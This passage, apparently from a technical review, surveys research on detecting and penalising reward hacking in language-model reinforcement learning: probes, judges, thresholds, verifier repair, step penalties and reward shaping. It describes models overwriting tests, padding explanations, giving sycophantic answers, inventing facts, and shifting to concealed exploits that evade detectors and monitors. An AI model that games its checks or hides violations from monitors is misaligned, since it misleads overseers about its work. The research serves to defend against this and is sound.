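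Anchor rollouts made little difference in Countdown-Code, but without them performance fell almost to zero in two toy environments. A developer may not have a related environment known to be free of loopholes from which to take these rollouts. In the toy experiments, it also worked to take them from the original environment and penalize the flagged ones, as Ward and colleagues did.

They deliberately chose environments and detectors for which penalties fail, so their results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. The detectors were simple programs with fixed blind spots, and none was a language-model judge. The method has also not yet been tested in reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. In the closest test, they trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained hacks, and only a fifth of those hacks were labeled. When prompted to cheat,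 the GRAFT model never did, while a model trained only on the sessions without hacks cheated about 30% of the time. Without that prompt, most methods had low hack rates and GRAFT had no clear advantage.

Ward and colleagues suggest that a developer with several detectors could use some for penalties and others for gradient routing. A detector that reliably recognises one exploit suits a penalty, which keeps that exploit from crowding out legitimate solutions. A detector with likely blind spots is safer to use for routing, because a missed exploit then receives no more reward than a caught one.

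## Choosing the detector and its threshold

Penalties, screening and gradient routing all need a detector, and a developer can choose from three kinds. The first, a rule, is a program that checks for a particular act, such as defining `run_tests()` or returning an altered puzzle. It takes almost no compute and is rarely wrong about that act. But someone has to know about the loophole before writing the rule, and by then it may be just as easy to close the loophole.

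An activation probe learns from labelled examples of good and bad behaviour, so nobody has to describe the loophole. In *Steering RL Training*, storing the activations required a fifth GPU and lengthened a run from about 3 hours to 3.5, for a total cost of about $60. *hacktrace* (2026), which uses probe scores to penalise shortcuts in code, compared two detectors. They added 0.1 and 0.7 seconds to training steps of about 107 seconds.

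A judge is a second language model that reads the task and the rollout and returns a score. Wong and colleagues told their judges how the environment checks answers and what reward hacking generally looks like, but did not mention the loophole. A run of 400 steps with 256 rollouts per step needs 102,400 judgements, so developers tend to choose a cheap judge. *Steering RL Training* used Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning for this reason. This judge recognised exploits with 67% accuracy on test data and about 50% during training.

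Developers can also combine detectors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models, with activation probes as the first layer and a model-based judge as the next. Running a judge only on the rollouts a probe flags saves money, but an exploit then escapes if it gets past either detector. Suppose the probe has 88% recall and a 40% false-alarm rate, the judge has 67% and 3.5%, and their errors are independent. Together they flag only 1.4% of honest rollouts, but they catch just 59% of exploits.

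### Setting the threshold

Probes and judges return scores, and the developer sets the threshold a score must reach to count as a flag. A lower threshold catches more exploits but also flags more honest work. Without labelled exploits from the environment, the developer has to set the threshold on other data. Wong and colleagues, for example, chose thresholds for their standard coding probe that gave false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on general examples of deception, then tested the probe on coding answers.

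| Intended false-alarm rate | Actual false-alarm rate | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% | 67% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% | 76% |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% | 70% |

The probe's rates on the new task differed from the intended ones. At the most sensitive setting, it flagged honest code four times as often as planned. The middle row has the highest accuracy, but hacking became less common in training as recall rose, and penalties with low recall did not reduce it. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend high recall even if it means many false alarms.

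Accuracy is a poor guide because it depends on how common exploits are. At the start of training in the overwrite-tests environment, hacking is so rare that a detector would be over 99.9% accurate if it never flagged anything. A detector with perfect recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 13 honest rollouts per step and very rarely a real hacking attempt.

These false alarms do harm because a penalty discourages the whole rollout, including any sound code. Suppose four of sixteen rollouts solve a problem, the other twelve fail without hacking, and the detector wrongly flags one of the failures. With the standard penalty of 3, the flagged failure gets an advantage of −2.25, compared with −0.36 for the other failures, so training discourages everything in it about six times as strongly. If the detector flags one of the correct solutions instead, that solution's advantage drops from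 +1.73 to −0.48, the same as a failure's.

### Simulated detectors with random errors

Simulated detectors make random errors, so they can show the effect of accuracy without the quirks of a particular detector. *Steering RL Training* tested accuracies of 90% and 70% over three seeds. With penalties, the average hack rate for the 90% detector was 15% because one run failed, while no run with the 70% detector ended above 20%. This difference is much more likely to be luck than a benefit of less accurate labels.

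Across the simulated detectors, the probe and the judge, higher detector accuracy during training correlated with better legitimate performance (0.75 under penalties and 0.83 under screening). Accuracy had no statistically significant relationship with the hack rate.

Wong and colleagues repeated the test with ten seeds and added a detector with 50% accuracy, which flags exploits and honest rollouts equally often. This time, higher accuracy went with less hacking and better legitimate performance. The break-even calculation predicts the same order. At a solve rate of 35% with the 90% detector, the standard penalty gives honest attempts a higher average reward than exploits. With the 70% detector, exploits still earn more, and with the 50% detector, the penalty does not narrow the gap.

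### Why real detectors did worse

The standard probe was 76% accurate in tests, and the standard judge, Qwen3 235B, was 86% accurate. Most runs that used either one for the penalty still ended in hacking. Legitimate performance finished slightly below the untrained model's with the probe and slightly above it with the judge. The simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat the probe and the judge on both measures.

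Part of the gap between the judge and the simulated 90% detector comes from the judge's lower recall, 67% against 90%. But recall can't explain how the judge compared with the simulated 70% detector. The judge's recall exceeded its false-alarm rate by 64 percentage points, and the 70% detector's by 40, so based on average rewards, the judge should have deterred hacking better. The probe's margin was 41 points, about the same as the 70% detector's.

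Simulated and real detectors also make different kinds of errors. A simulated detector with 90% recall has a 90% chance of catching any exploit, whatever its form. A real detector with the same recall may always catch nine of ten equally common kinds of exploit and always miss the tenth. Training then reinforces the tenth kind, and recall falls as that kind becomes more common. Accuracy measured on a fixed set of answers does not reveal this drop.

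Training against a detector can also make it less accurate. In the first three runs penalised with the Qwen judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same runs, the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30–34%. Checking the trained model with a different judge may therefore provide less independent evidence than it seems to.

### The probe that worked and the probe that failed

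Reward hacking did not appear in any of the three runs with a probe penalty in *Steering RL Training* (2025), but it appeared in most of Wong and colleagues' ten later runs with their standard probe. The later runs were twice as long, and their probe, unlike the 2025 one, had not been trained on exploits from the same environment.

The 2025 probe was only 80% accurate during training, yet it did better than the simulated detector with 90% accuracy. *Steering RL Training* suggests that it may have recognised precursors of hacking. The accuracy figure is also misleading because these runs contained almost no exploits, so 80% accuracy means that the probe wrongly flagged about a fifth of the honest rollouts. Its recall, which is what stops an exploit from spreading, may well have been higher than the simulated detector's.

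When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on answers from three models that had already learned to hack, the probe had 92% recall in tests and suppressed hacking across ten seeds. The choice of training data therefore probably explains most of the difference between the two years, but according to their appendix, these runs used easier problems, where hacking is less common anyway. A developer who already has three models that hack could also often close the loophole instead of training a probe.

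### Stronger judges

Wong and colleagues compared four judges on coding answers before using them in training.

| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 86% | 67% | 3.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 85% | 67% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87% | 84% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92% | 87% | 4.7% |

Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 look interchangeable here, but GLM 5.1 scores higher on general tests of capability. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge hacked less and solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse, so extra reasoning is not a reliable substitute for a better judge. Wong and colleagues tested only four judges in one environment, and they call for more tests.

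A developer can run a short trial and compare the judge's flags with correct labels as training goes on. This gives better information than a static benchmark and requires labelling only a sample.

### Improved designs for medical chat and biographies

In their other two environments, Wong and colleagues then lowered the threshold while also replacing some hard tasks with easier ones and using either a more capable judge or, for probes, screening instead of a penalty.

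In medical chat, the standard probe caught 18% of the sycophantic answers and flagged 10% of honest ones, and penalising its flags did not reduce the hack rate. The lower threshold raised recall to 75% and false alarms to 48%. The detector is still weak at this threshold, but it leaves a quarter of the exploits and about half of the honest answers unflagged, which roughly halves the ratio of exploits to honest answers in the update. With all three changes, each of which contributed, the hack rate fell to the level of models trained without the loophole. The judge design matched this, lowering the hack rate by 23.2 percentage points with no loss of performance.

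The detectors' results differed much more on biographies. Neither standard detector reduced how often models invented facts. The improved judge lowered the hack rate by 86.2 points, which required both the better judge and the lower threshold. The final share of claims supported by Wikipedia was 0.32, compared with 0.11 for untreated models and 0.49 for models trained without the loophole.

The improved biography probe had much less effect. It had 68% recall on test data but only about 30% on the invented facts that appeared during training. Its false-alarm rate on the test data was 32%, so it may have flagged those invented facts no more often than honest biographies. No threshold or penalty can make up for that, so the developer needs a different detector.

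### What the verifier's reward cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) ask in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* how much a developer could learn about exploits without such an outside detector. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer and that training follows the exact gradient of the reward. Let p be the share of rollouts that pass and h the share of those passes that are exploits. The share of tasks truly solved is then p(1 − h). If p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while h rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the reward increases by a third, but the share truly solved falls from 0.42 to 0.40.

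They show that h grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + h\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the gradients of the log-probability of a correct answer, an exploit and a rejected answer. Each gives the direction of parameter change that makes that kind of answer more likely. The left-hand term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones help exploits even more, but it can also be negative and hold exploits back. The right-hand term is never negative and grows with h, so common exploits reinforce themselves. While exploits are rare, the left-hand term largely determines whether they become common.

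The paper's main result concerns the training record, which consists of the prompts, rollouts, rewards and everything computed from them. Suppose the verifier accepts the same answers in two cases, but all of them are correct in the first and some are exploits in the second. The records then have the same distribution, so an alarm based only on them must go off equally often in both cases, and its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. For the same reason, no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer exploits without risking the loss of correct answers.

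This worst-case result treats every labelling of the accepted answers as possible, but developers usually know more than that. For example, a rule against defining `run_tests()` is based on knowing that a solution doesn't need to define it, and a judge's verdict is based on knowledge of what working code looks like. The theorem shows that such knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the reward curve.

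Moya and colleagues obtain it from audits, which reveal whether particular accepted answers are correct. They use the audited exploits to estimate ∇p_H, the direction in which exploits become more likely. They then remove the part of it that lies along the verifier's own gradient g, and push the model the opposite way:

$$u = -\lambda\left(\nabla p_H - \frac{g\cdot\nabla p_H}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

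Because u is at right angles to g, adding it to the update does not change how fast the pass rate grows at that moment. Every pass is either a correct answer or an exploit, so whatever probability the correction takes from exploits goes to correct answers. In a small test problem, a version of the correction that kept the part along g made both correct answers and exploits less likely at first.

They tested the method by training Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that began incorrectly but ended in the right two digits, so the model could pass by copying it. With ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of answers passed the verifier, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

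Auditing a quarter of the answers worked well partly because there was one main exploit, so the audited cases resembled the rest. If there are many unrelated exploits, making the ones an audit finds less likely may not affect the others. The paper's guarantee requires audits that cover every exploit the model produces. Still, the correction acts directly on the update, so it avoids GRPO's normalisation, which would cancel much of a larger penalty.

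### Repairing the verifier first

A developer can also work on the verifier itself. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares training on an exact reward with training on seven kinds of flawed verifier. In each task, a program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool an AI agent tries to use, and the model must explain the decision by naming the features that caused it. The correct answer can be computed exactly, so the researchers could score every explanation correctly while training the model on the flawed score.

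The model began with a true score of 0.731 and trained for 150 steps. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two seeds.

| Verifier | Its own score late in training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| One rule of the program missing | 0.619, 0.458 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 1.000 | 0.865 |
| Treats some related features as the same | 0.961, 0.975 | 0.844, 0.806 |
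| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.814 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.456 | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Checks only that no cause is missing | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Checks only that the reasons suffice | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |

The last two verifiers do not penalise irrelevant reasons, and the model learned to pad its explanations. Late in training, one cited eight features when three determined the decision. With the verifier that checks only the decision, every rollout soon earned full reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

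Random errors also did harm here. Misreading each feature 15% of the time affects about 80% of explanations, and it did almost as much damage as the verifier that rewarded padding. But the noisy verifier's score stayed low, so a developer would have noticed a problem, whereas the verifiers that rewarded padding gave near-perfect scores while the model got worse.

The harm depended largely on whether the verifier ranked answers correctly. Before training, the researchers wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher. The verifier that checked only the decision did so 50% of the time, and the one that checked only sufficiency did so 21% of the time. The verifiers with a missing rule did so 2–4% of the time and did no clear harm, even though their scores were far too low. GRPO learns from comparisons within a group, so scores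 that are consistently too high or too low matter little.

For a given amount of misranking, verifiers that scored answers too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low. Scoring too high was still more harmful when the researchers repeated the experiments with other software and a second model, but the size of the ratio remained very uncertain. In all ten repeat runs, training on the sufficiency check produced a lower true score than training on the exact reward, and the difference was clear in seven. The loss was smaller than in the original experiments, at 0.02–0.10 compared with 0.22.

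This is a good argument for testing and repairing the verifier before adding a detector. The test needs no training run, and the repair may be as small as making irrelevant reasons count against an explanation. Arunkumar and colleagues didn't try penalizing padded explanations, so they don't show that repair works better than a penalty. Their largest models also had only about 4 billion parameters. But a penalty would at best restore the ranking of answers that a repaired verifier gives directly.

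### Do penalties favour undetected exploits?

Some researchers argue that penalties under imperfect detection are flawed in principle. Suppose an exploit has a plain form, which the detector catches with probability q₁, and a hidden form, which it catches with a lower probability q₂. With the rewards of the overwrite-tests environment and a penalty of λ, the two forms receive on average 3.5 − q₁λ and 3.5 − q₂λ. The hidden form receives (q₁ − q₂)λ more, so raising the penalty widens the gap. If the detector never catches the hidden form, no penalty can bring its reward below that of honest work.

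*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to agents that earn reward for completing a task and lose reward when a monitor detects a safety violation. If violations earn more reward on average, training can lead a model to treat safety rules as obstacles. More training may then make the model better at avoiding the monitor, and so less safe. Baum thinks a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive.

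*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reaches a more conditional result with a simple mathematical model. A penalty can restore honest effort on tasks where the system estimates a high chance of success. On other tasks, it replaces open cheating with concealed cheating if concealment reduces the system's net reward by less than the penalty it avoids and still leaves a higher net reward than honest work. On unsolvable tasks where cheating and concealment are easy, only near-certain detection deters concealment. The paper finds that withdrawing the reward for cheating, or rewarding honest reports that a task can't be solved, does not always shift cheating from open to concealed. In RLVR, the surest way to withdraw the reward is to close the loophole.

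Several training results fit the argument. The models that Ward and colleagues penalised moved to an exploit that the detector missed, and most of the runs in which Wong and colleagues used a standard probe or judge still ended in hacking.

Other results show that this outcome is avoidable. Penalties with perfect labels kept hacking near zero, probes trained on the exploit suppressed it, and the improved biography judge, though imperfect, almost eliminated hacking. In *hacktrace*, stronger penalties suppressed shortcuts, but a weak penalty of λ = 1, under which a caught shortcut can still earn more than an honest failure, let 30–39% through. Under the penalties, 16–17% of attempts were honest solutions that also passed hidden tests, compared with 3–6% under ordinary GRPO.

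Any blind spot in a detector therefore creates an incentive to exploit it, but training reinforces such exploits only if the model sometimes produces them. A small model in an environment with one loophole may never produce one. More capable models in richer environments have more ways to succeed dishonestly, so clean results from small environments are weak evidence of how those models will behave.

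Whether the detector is used in training also matters. Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, prepared a detector on an early version of a coding model, without any model-written examples of hacking. The unchanged detector still recognised hacking in a later version, after reinforcement learning had made hacking more common. In a separate test, using the same representation to guide training reduced hacking and increased honest solutions. The first result shows that a detector can keep working through ordinary changes in a model, which is easier than continuing to work when the model is trained against it.

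The economists Gans and Holden (2026) conclude in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives concealment and the agent can't learn in advance which cases the audit will cover. Large sanctions make up for infrequent checks, although GRPO's normalisation limits how far they can do so. Gans and Holden argue that if agents can erase the evidence, deterrence has to come from reducing the gain from misconduct or making concealment harder.

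Hochberg proposes that developers who use a penalty compare the training detector with an independent one. If the training detector's flags disappear but the other's don't, the exploits have probably just become harder to see. The unused judges lost so much accuracy in Wong and colleagues' runs that the independent check should be of a different kind, such as stricter tests or human review of a random sample of passing rollouts.

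## Penalties and credits for single steps

A penalty on a whole rollout also discourages any sound code in it. In tasks that take many steps, a program can often identify which command broke a rule, so the developer can penalise only that command. The developer can also give credit for useful steps. Both are forms of reward shaping, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that the model may learn to exploit any added reward term.

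### Penalising a forbidden action

Li and Shi designed RLVP, published in July 2026, for agents that make phone calls or resolve support tickets on a person's behalf. Such an agent might settle a billing dispute by calling outside business hours or by skipping a bank's authentication step. A reward for settling the dispute doesn't discourage this, and may encourage it if the shortcut works.

RLVP adds a rule engine, an ordinary program that examines each action and the state of the environment just before it. The engine subtracts λ from the score of the action's tokens if the action breaks a rule, and adds β if it meets an obligation, such as making a required check. The outcome reward is unchanged, and the training program normalises it separately from the step scores before adding the two.

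Li and Shi tested the method on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, where the rules forbade destructive commands such as deleting whole directories. They trained Qwen3-4B with five seeds per condition.

| | Outcome reward only | With step penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |
| Share of tasks solved | 0.122 ± 0.076 | 0.097 ± 0.060 |

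Violations fell by more than 80%, and this was not because the agent did less. The difference in task success was within the noise, but both versions solved only about a tenth of the tasks, so the experiment can't show how much the penalties would reduce a capable model's success. In simpler system-administration and customer-service tasks, models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters kept high success rates while nearly all their episodes became free of violations.

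### Learning when every rollout fails

Step penalties can create differences in reward within a group where every rollout fails, which gives GRPO something to learn from. If O is the outcome reward, Φ the total of a rollout's step scores and w their weight, the reward is R = O + wΦ, and its variance within a group is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2w\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi)$$

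When all eight rollouts in a group fail, the first and last terms are zero. If two of the eight ran a forbidden command and lost one point each, Var(Φ) is 0.19, and the model can learn to avoid the command even though it can't yet do the task. The signal disappears once all the rollouts break the rule equally often or none of them break it.

Li and Shi checked this on software bugs that were too hard for their 8-billion-parameter agent, which solved essentially none of them in any run. With the outcome reward alone, the agent took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With step scores, it reached 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another. Some of that rise is expected because the step scores give credit for running tests and editing files. The drop in untested edits and repeated failed commands is better evidence, since those changes came from penalties. These better habits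 did not lead to any repaired bugs during the experiment.

Credits for progress are less dependable than penalties because the model must make some progress to earn them. In software repair, a natural measure of progress is the share of initially failing tests that pass after the repair. Of 48 repair tasks Li and Shi examined, two thirds had only one failing test, so partial credit was impossible. On the rest, a 30-billion-parameter model scored zero in all 156 rollouts. Credits worked better in theorem proving, where a proof checker can count the remaining goals. A 4-billion-parameter model that earned credit for each goal it removed reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 training iterations, compared with 7.0 when it was trained on the outcome reward alone.

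Before training, a developer can find out which case applies by sampling a few groups from the model and checking whether their step scores differ.

### The collapse into inaction

If penalties are the only training signal, the best policy is to do nothing, because inaction is never penalized, and the agent learns this policy. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-30B to prove theorems with a penalty for each proof step that caused an error and no reward for finishing. The success rate fell to essentially zero with all three seeds. When they added credits for progress, one run recovered to full success, but the other two still collapsed.

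The same thing can happen on hard tasks with an outcome reward, because that reward contributes nothing until a rollout succeeds. Rules that fit the task badly make it more likely. In simulated airline customer service, general rules such as confirming before a call led the agent to stop making risky calls, and training collapsed within a few iterations. Rules taken from the airline's own policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided the collapse but did no better than the outcome reward alone. Those rules specified which changes were allowed, but not which ones the customer wanted.

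From these results Li and Shi derive four design rules:

1. Penalise specific acts that a program can check, never a lack of progress.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant act.
4. Make sure that the model sometimes performs the compliant act, and that neither the penalty nor the credit depends on something it can fake.

The comparison between the full recipe and reduced versions used held-out tasks and five seeds. The outcome reward alone gave high success but many violations. The penalty without credits or a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour did not reliably give both high success and few violations. The full recipe did, but it also phases out the step scores once the agent complies, so the comparison supports the combination more than any single rule.

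Another task also supports the fourth rule. In it, the agent could write to a protected file only after reading an access list and requesting permission. Otherwise the write did nothing but still reported success. The untrained model never read the list, so it never earned the credit for reading it, and every method based on reward alone ended with a success rate of zero. One demonstration was enough for training to reach a 100% success rate.

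The evidence against using a language model instead of the rule engine is weaker. A 1.7-billion-parameter agent committed 0.38 violations per episode under a rule penalty and about 0.94 when a copy of the same model judged its actions. The judge missed no violations, and only about 6% of its flags were wrong, but Li and Shi blame those false alarms for the failure. The agent's task success under the rule penalty was 0.33 ± 0.47 over three seeds, which is what one fully successful run and two complete failures would give, yet Li and Shi call the rule decisive on every seed.

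### What carries over to exploits

The rules in RLVP mostly concern conduct that doesn't decide whether the agent succeeds. An exploit is different, because it is the reason the rollout earned its reward. The variance formula shows the consequence. Suppose that exploits are the only rollouts in a group that pass, and that each earns an outcome reward of 1 and a step score of −1. Then Φ = −O, and the formula reduces to

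$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = (1-w)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(O)$$

At w = 1 this is the same as parity for whole rollouts, and below 1 the exploit still yields a net gain in reward. A small penalty can teach an agent not to delete files when deleting them gains nothing, but the same penalty may have no effect on test tampering.

Penalising single tokens can also leave the rest of an exploit rewarded. In a group of seven failures and one exploit, the outcome reward gives every token of the exploit an advantage of +2.65. A strong step penalty can make the lines that overwrite the tests less likely, but the rest of the program, a failed attempt at the problem, keeps its +2.65, so training would reinforce bad code. A developer can avoid this by first removing the outcome reward from the detected exploit and then penalising only the lines that tamper with the tests. All eight outcome advantages then become zero,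 the tampering lines receive a negative advantage, and any sound code around them goes unpunished.

A rule against exploits misses correct solutions that overwrite the tests, but a rule against the act of overwriting covers them. A step penalty for defining the test function would apply to these solutions, though the solutions themselves could still earn their reward.

Li and Shi would penalise editing test files, among other acts, but in their example hidden tests decide the outcome, so the edit doesn't increase reward. The Qwen Team penalises looking up published fixes, which comes closer to testing a penalty on behaviour that does increase reward.

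### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A credit for progress can itself become the goal. In an early experiment, an agent that earned a bonus for riding a bicycle towards a target learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus again and again. Potential-based shaping prevents this by taking back the credit when the agent loses the progress. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, give the formula, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999:

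$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here Φ now stands for a potential, a number that measures how promising a situation is, instead of a total of step scores. The agent moves from situation s to s′, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. With γ = 1, the agent earns the change in potential. The table shows an agent repairing a bug in three steps.

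| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the failing test | 0 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Finds the faulty line | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Submits a repair | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

The shaping rewards add up to zero for any route, because each potential is added once and subtracted once, and the potential is set to zero at the end. If the starting potential were not zero, every route from that start would lose the same amount. With a discount, the discounted shaping rewards cancel in the same way. Shaping therefore doesn't change the order of the routes by total reward, and the best policy stays the same.

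Because of this guarantee, potential-based shaping keeps a helpful bonus from creating a new loophole, but it also preserves any loophole already in the verifier. If an agent passes the tests by tampering with them, the outcome reward is 1, and no potential can change the total. If a developer set the potential to −1 as soon as the agent edits a test file, the agent would lose one point for the edit and get it back on submitting.

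If the training program adds the shaping rewards into one score per rollout, they also have no effect under GRPO, because they shift the score of every rollout for the same prompt equally. They can matter only when the program credits steps separately. The progress credits in theorem proving, however, apparently work because the agent keeps them when a proof fails. Failed rollouts can then differ in total reward, but the guarantee no longer applies.

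Later methods turn an arbitrary bonus into this safe form by adding it during the episode and subtracting it at the end. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one condition for this, that the bonus at each step must not depend on later actions. The subtraction can also cause serious problems in long episodes. Later rewards are discounted more, so the final deduction must be larger to cancel the bonus. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, it is about 23,000 times the discounted bonus. When Forbes and colleagues tried such a method on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, the agent never scored a point.

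### ADOPS and scores for reasoning steps

Their alternative, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only when the bonus would make a worse action look at least as good as a better one, or would make one of the best actions look worse than the others. It then changes the bonus just enough to restore the order. The proof assumes that estimates of how much reward follows each action are accurate, and that training never settles on a policy when changing one action would give a clearly better policy. In Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS did better than the earlier methods with the same kind of guarantee, and a variant that phased in the correction also beat the uncorrected bonus.

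Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapt the idea to RLVR with a process reward model, a model that scores each line of reasoning. If its scores are simply added up, a long and plausible argument for a wrong answer can earn more than a short correct one. Suppose P is the sum of the step scores in a rollout, and P* is the highest such sum among correct rollouts, or zero if that is higher. For a whole rollout, the ADOPS correction amounts to

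$$\text{total reward} = \begin{cases} 1 + P^* & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ \min(P,\ 1 + P^* - \varepsilon) & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

where ε is a very small number. All correct answers tie for first place, and no wrong answer can reach them. The proof relies on several features of text generation: the state depends only on what the model has written, the rollout is complete before scoring, and a correct answer earns exactly 1. A developer also needs to know P*, which in practice means estimating it from the correct answers sampled so far.

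The paper also adapts a simpler method, which subtracts the rollout's average step score from each step's score. The corrected scores then add up to zero, and without a discount there is no growing repayment.

Forbes and colleagues tested both corrections on about 84,000 recorded rollouts for 5,750 multiple-choice questions. Each line of reasoning carried a label of +1 or −1. With uncorrected step scores, 3.2% of the rollouts were wrong answers with the highest total for their question. Another 44.8% were correct answers without the highest total, but many of these may have scored below only other correct answers, which is harmless. Each correction reduced both figures to zero. This confirms that the formulas work as proved, but the researchers trained no model, so the test doesn't show how the corrections affect accuracy or stability.

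The guarantee covers only which answers rank first, but GRPO also learns from the rest. Take four rollouts, two correct and two wrong, with P* = 2 and ε = 0.01. The step scores of the two wrong answers add up to 5 and −3. After the correction, the correct answers score 3 each and the wrong ones score 2.99 and −3. If GRPO uses these totals, the plausible wrong answer, at 2.99, gets an advantage of +0.57, almost the same as the +0.58 for each correct answer. Training would reinforce it for as long as the group contained answers as weak as the one at −3. Subtracting the average avoids this because the totals return to 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

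A more basic problem is that ADOPS relies on the verifier to determine which answers are correct, so it would raise an exploit to the same total as a legitimate solution. If a developer had given the exploit a negative step score, the correction would cancel it. The method suits cases where the verifier is reliable but the process reward model is not, whereas most of the exploits discussed so far come from an unreliable verifier.

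Changing how step scores are combined can also help when the process reward model is unreliable. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes work that replaced the sum of future step scores with their minimum, which substantially reduced hacking. A model can make up for a bad step in a sum by adding many easy ones, but extra steps can't raise the minimum.

### Penalties for format in medical questions

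Some added terms apply to a part of the answer's format. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained models on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The model had to reason inside one pair of tags and answer inside another. It could earn the reward without doing so properly, either by stating the answer in the reasoning section with no argument or by putting its reasoning outside the tags. They used the reward

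$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The penalty P_answer is the similarity between the reasoning section and phrases such as "the correct answer is", applied only if it exceeds a threshold. P_structural is a fixed penalty for too many words before the reasoning section.

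The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 from the same source and 200 from another. The table compares these models with models fine-tuned without the added penalties.

| Model and test | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Violations without | Violations with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, same source | 41% | 42% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2, other source | 20% | 15% | 32% | 36% |
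| Qwen2.5, same source | 34% | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5, other source | 19% | 19% | 45% | 20% |

Qwen2.5's formatting clearly improved in both tests. Llama-3.2 improved only on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, it became less accurate and broke the format slightly more often. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.2 had broken the format in only 3% of its answers to familiar questions. Tarek and Beheshti suggest that the test with unfamiliar questions demands broader knowledge, which might explain the lower accuracy but is unlikely to explain the format errors. The reported spread is also wide, at ±30 percentage points for Qwen2.5's accuracy of 40%.

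The penalty for leaking the answer is at most 0.5, so a correct guess with no reasoning still earns at least 0.5 if its format is otherwise right. An attempt with real reasoning but a wrong answer earns 0, so guessing remains the better strategy on questions the model can't work out. The researchers counted violations with the same two checks that set the penalties, so the table would miss empty reasoning that a model had learned to word differently.

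### Answers that satisfy the constraints but ignore the request

Instruction-following tasks often combine a request with constraints that a program can check, for example "explain this function" and "use no word more than five times". The verifier checks only the constraints. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a trained model answered that request with the single word "config" and passed.

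They trained five model configurations, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on the verifier's reward. The average share of constraints satisfied on IFBench, a benchmark of this kind, rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. Answer quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

Their correction, CALIF, adds a measure of whether the text looks like an answer to the request. The model from before training computes the average log-probability per token of the new answer, given the request without the constraints. Call this ℓ. The same model also supplies two reference values. It writes one answer to the request with the constraints, which gives ℓ₀, and one to the request alone, which gives ℓ₁. If v is the share of constraints the new answer satisfies, the reward is

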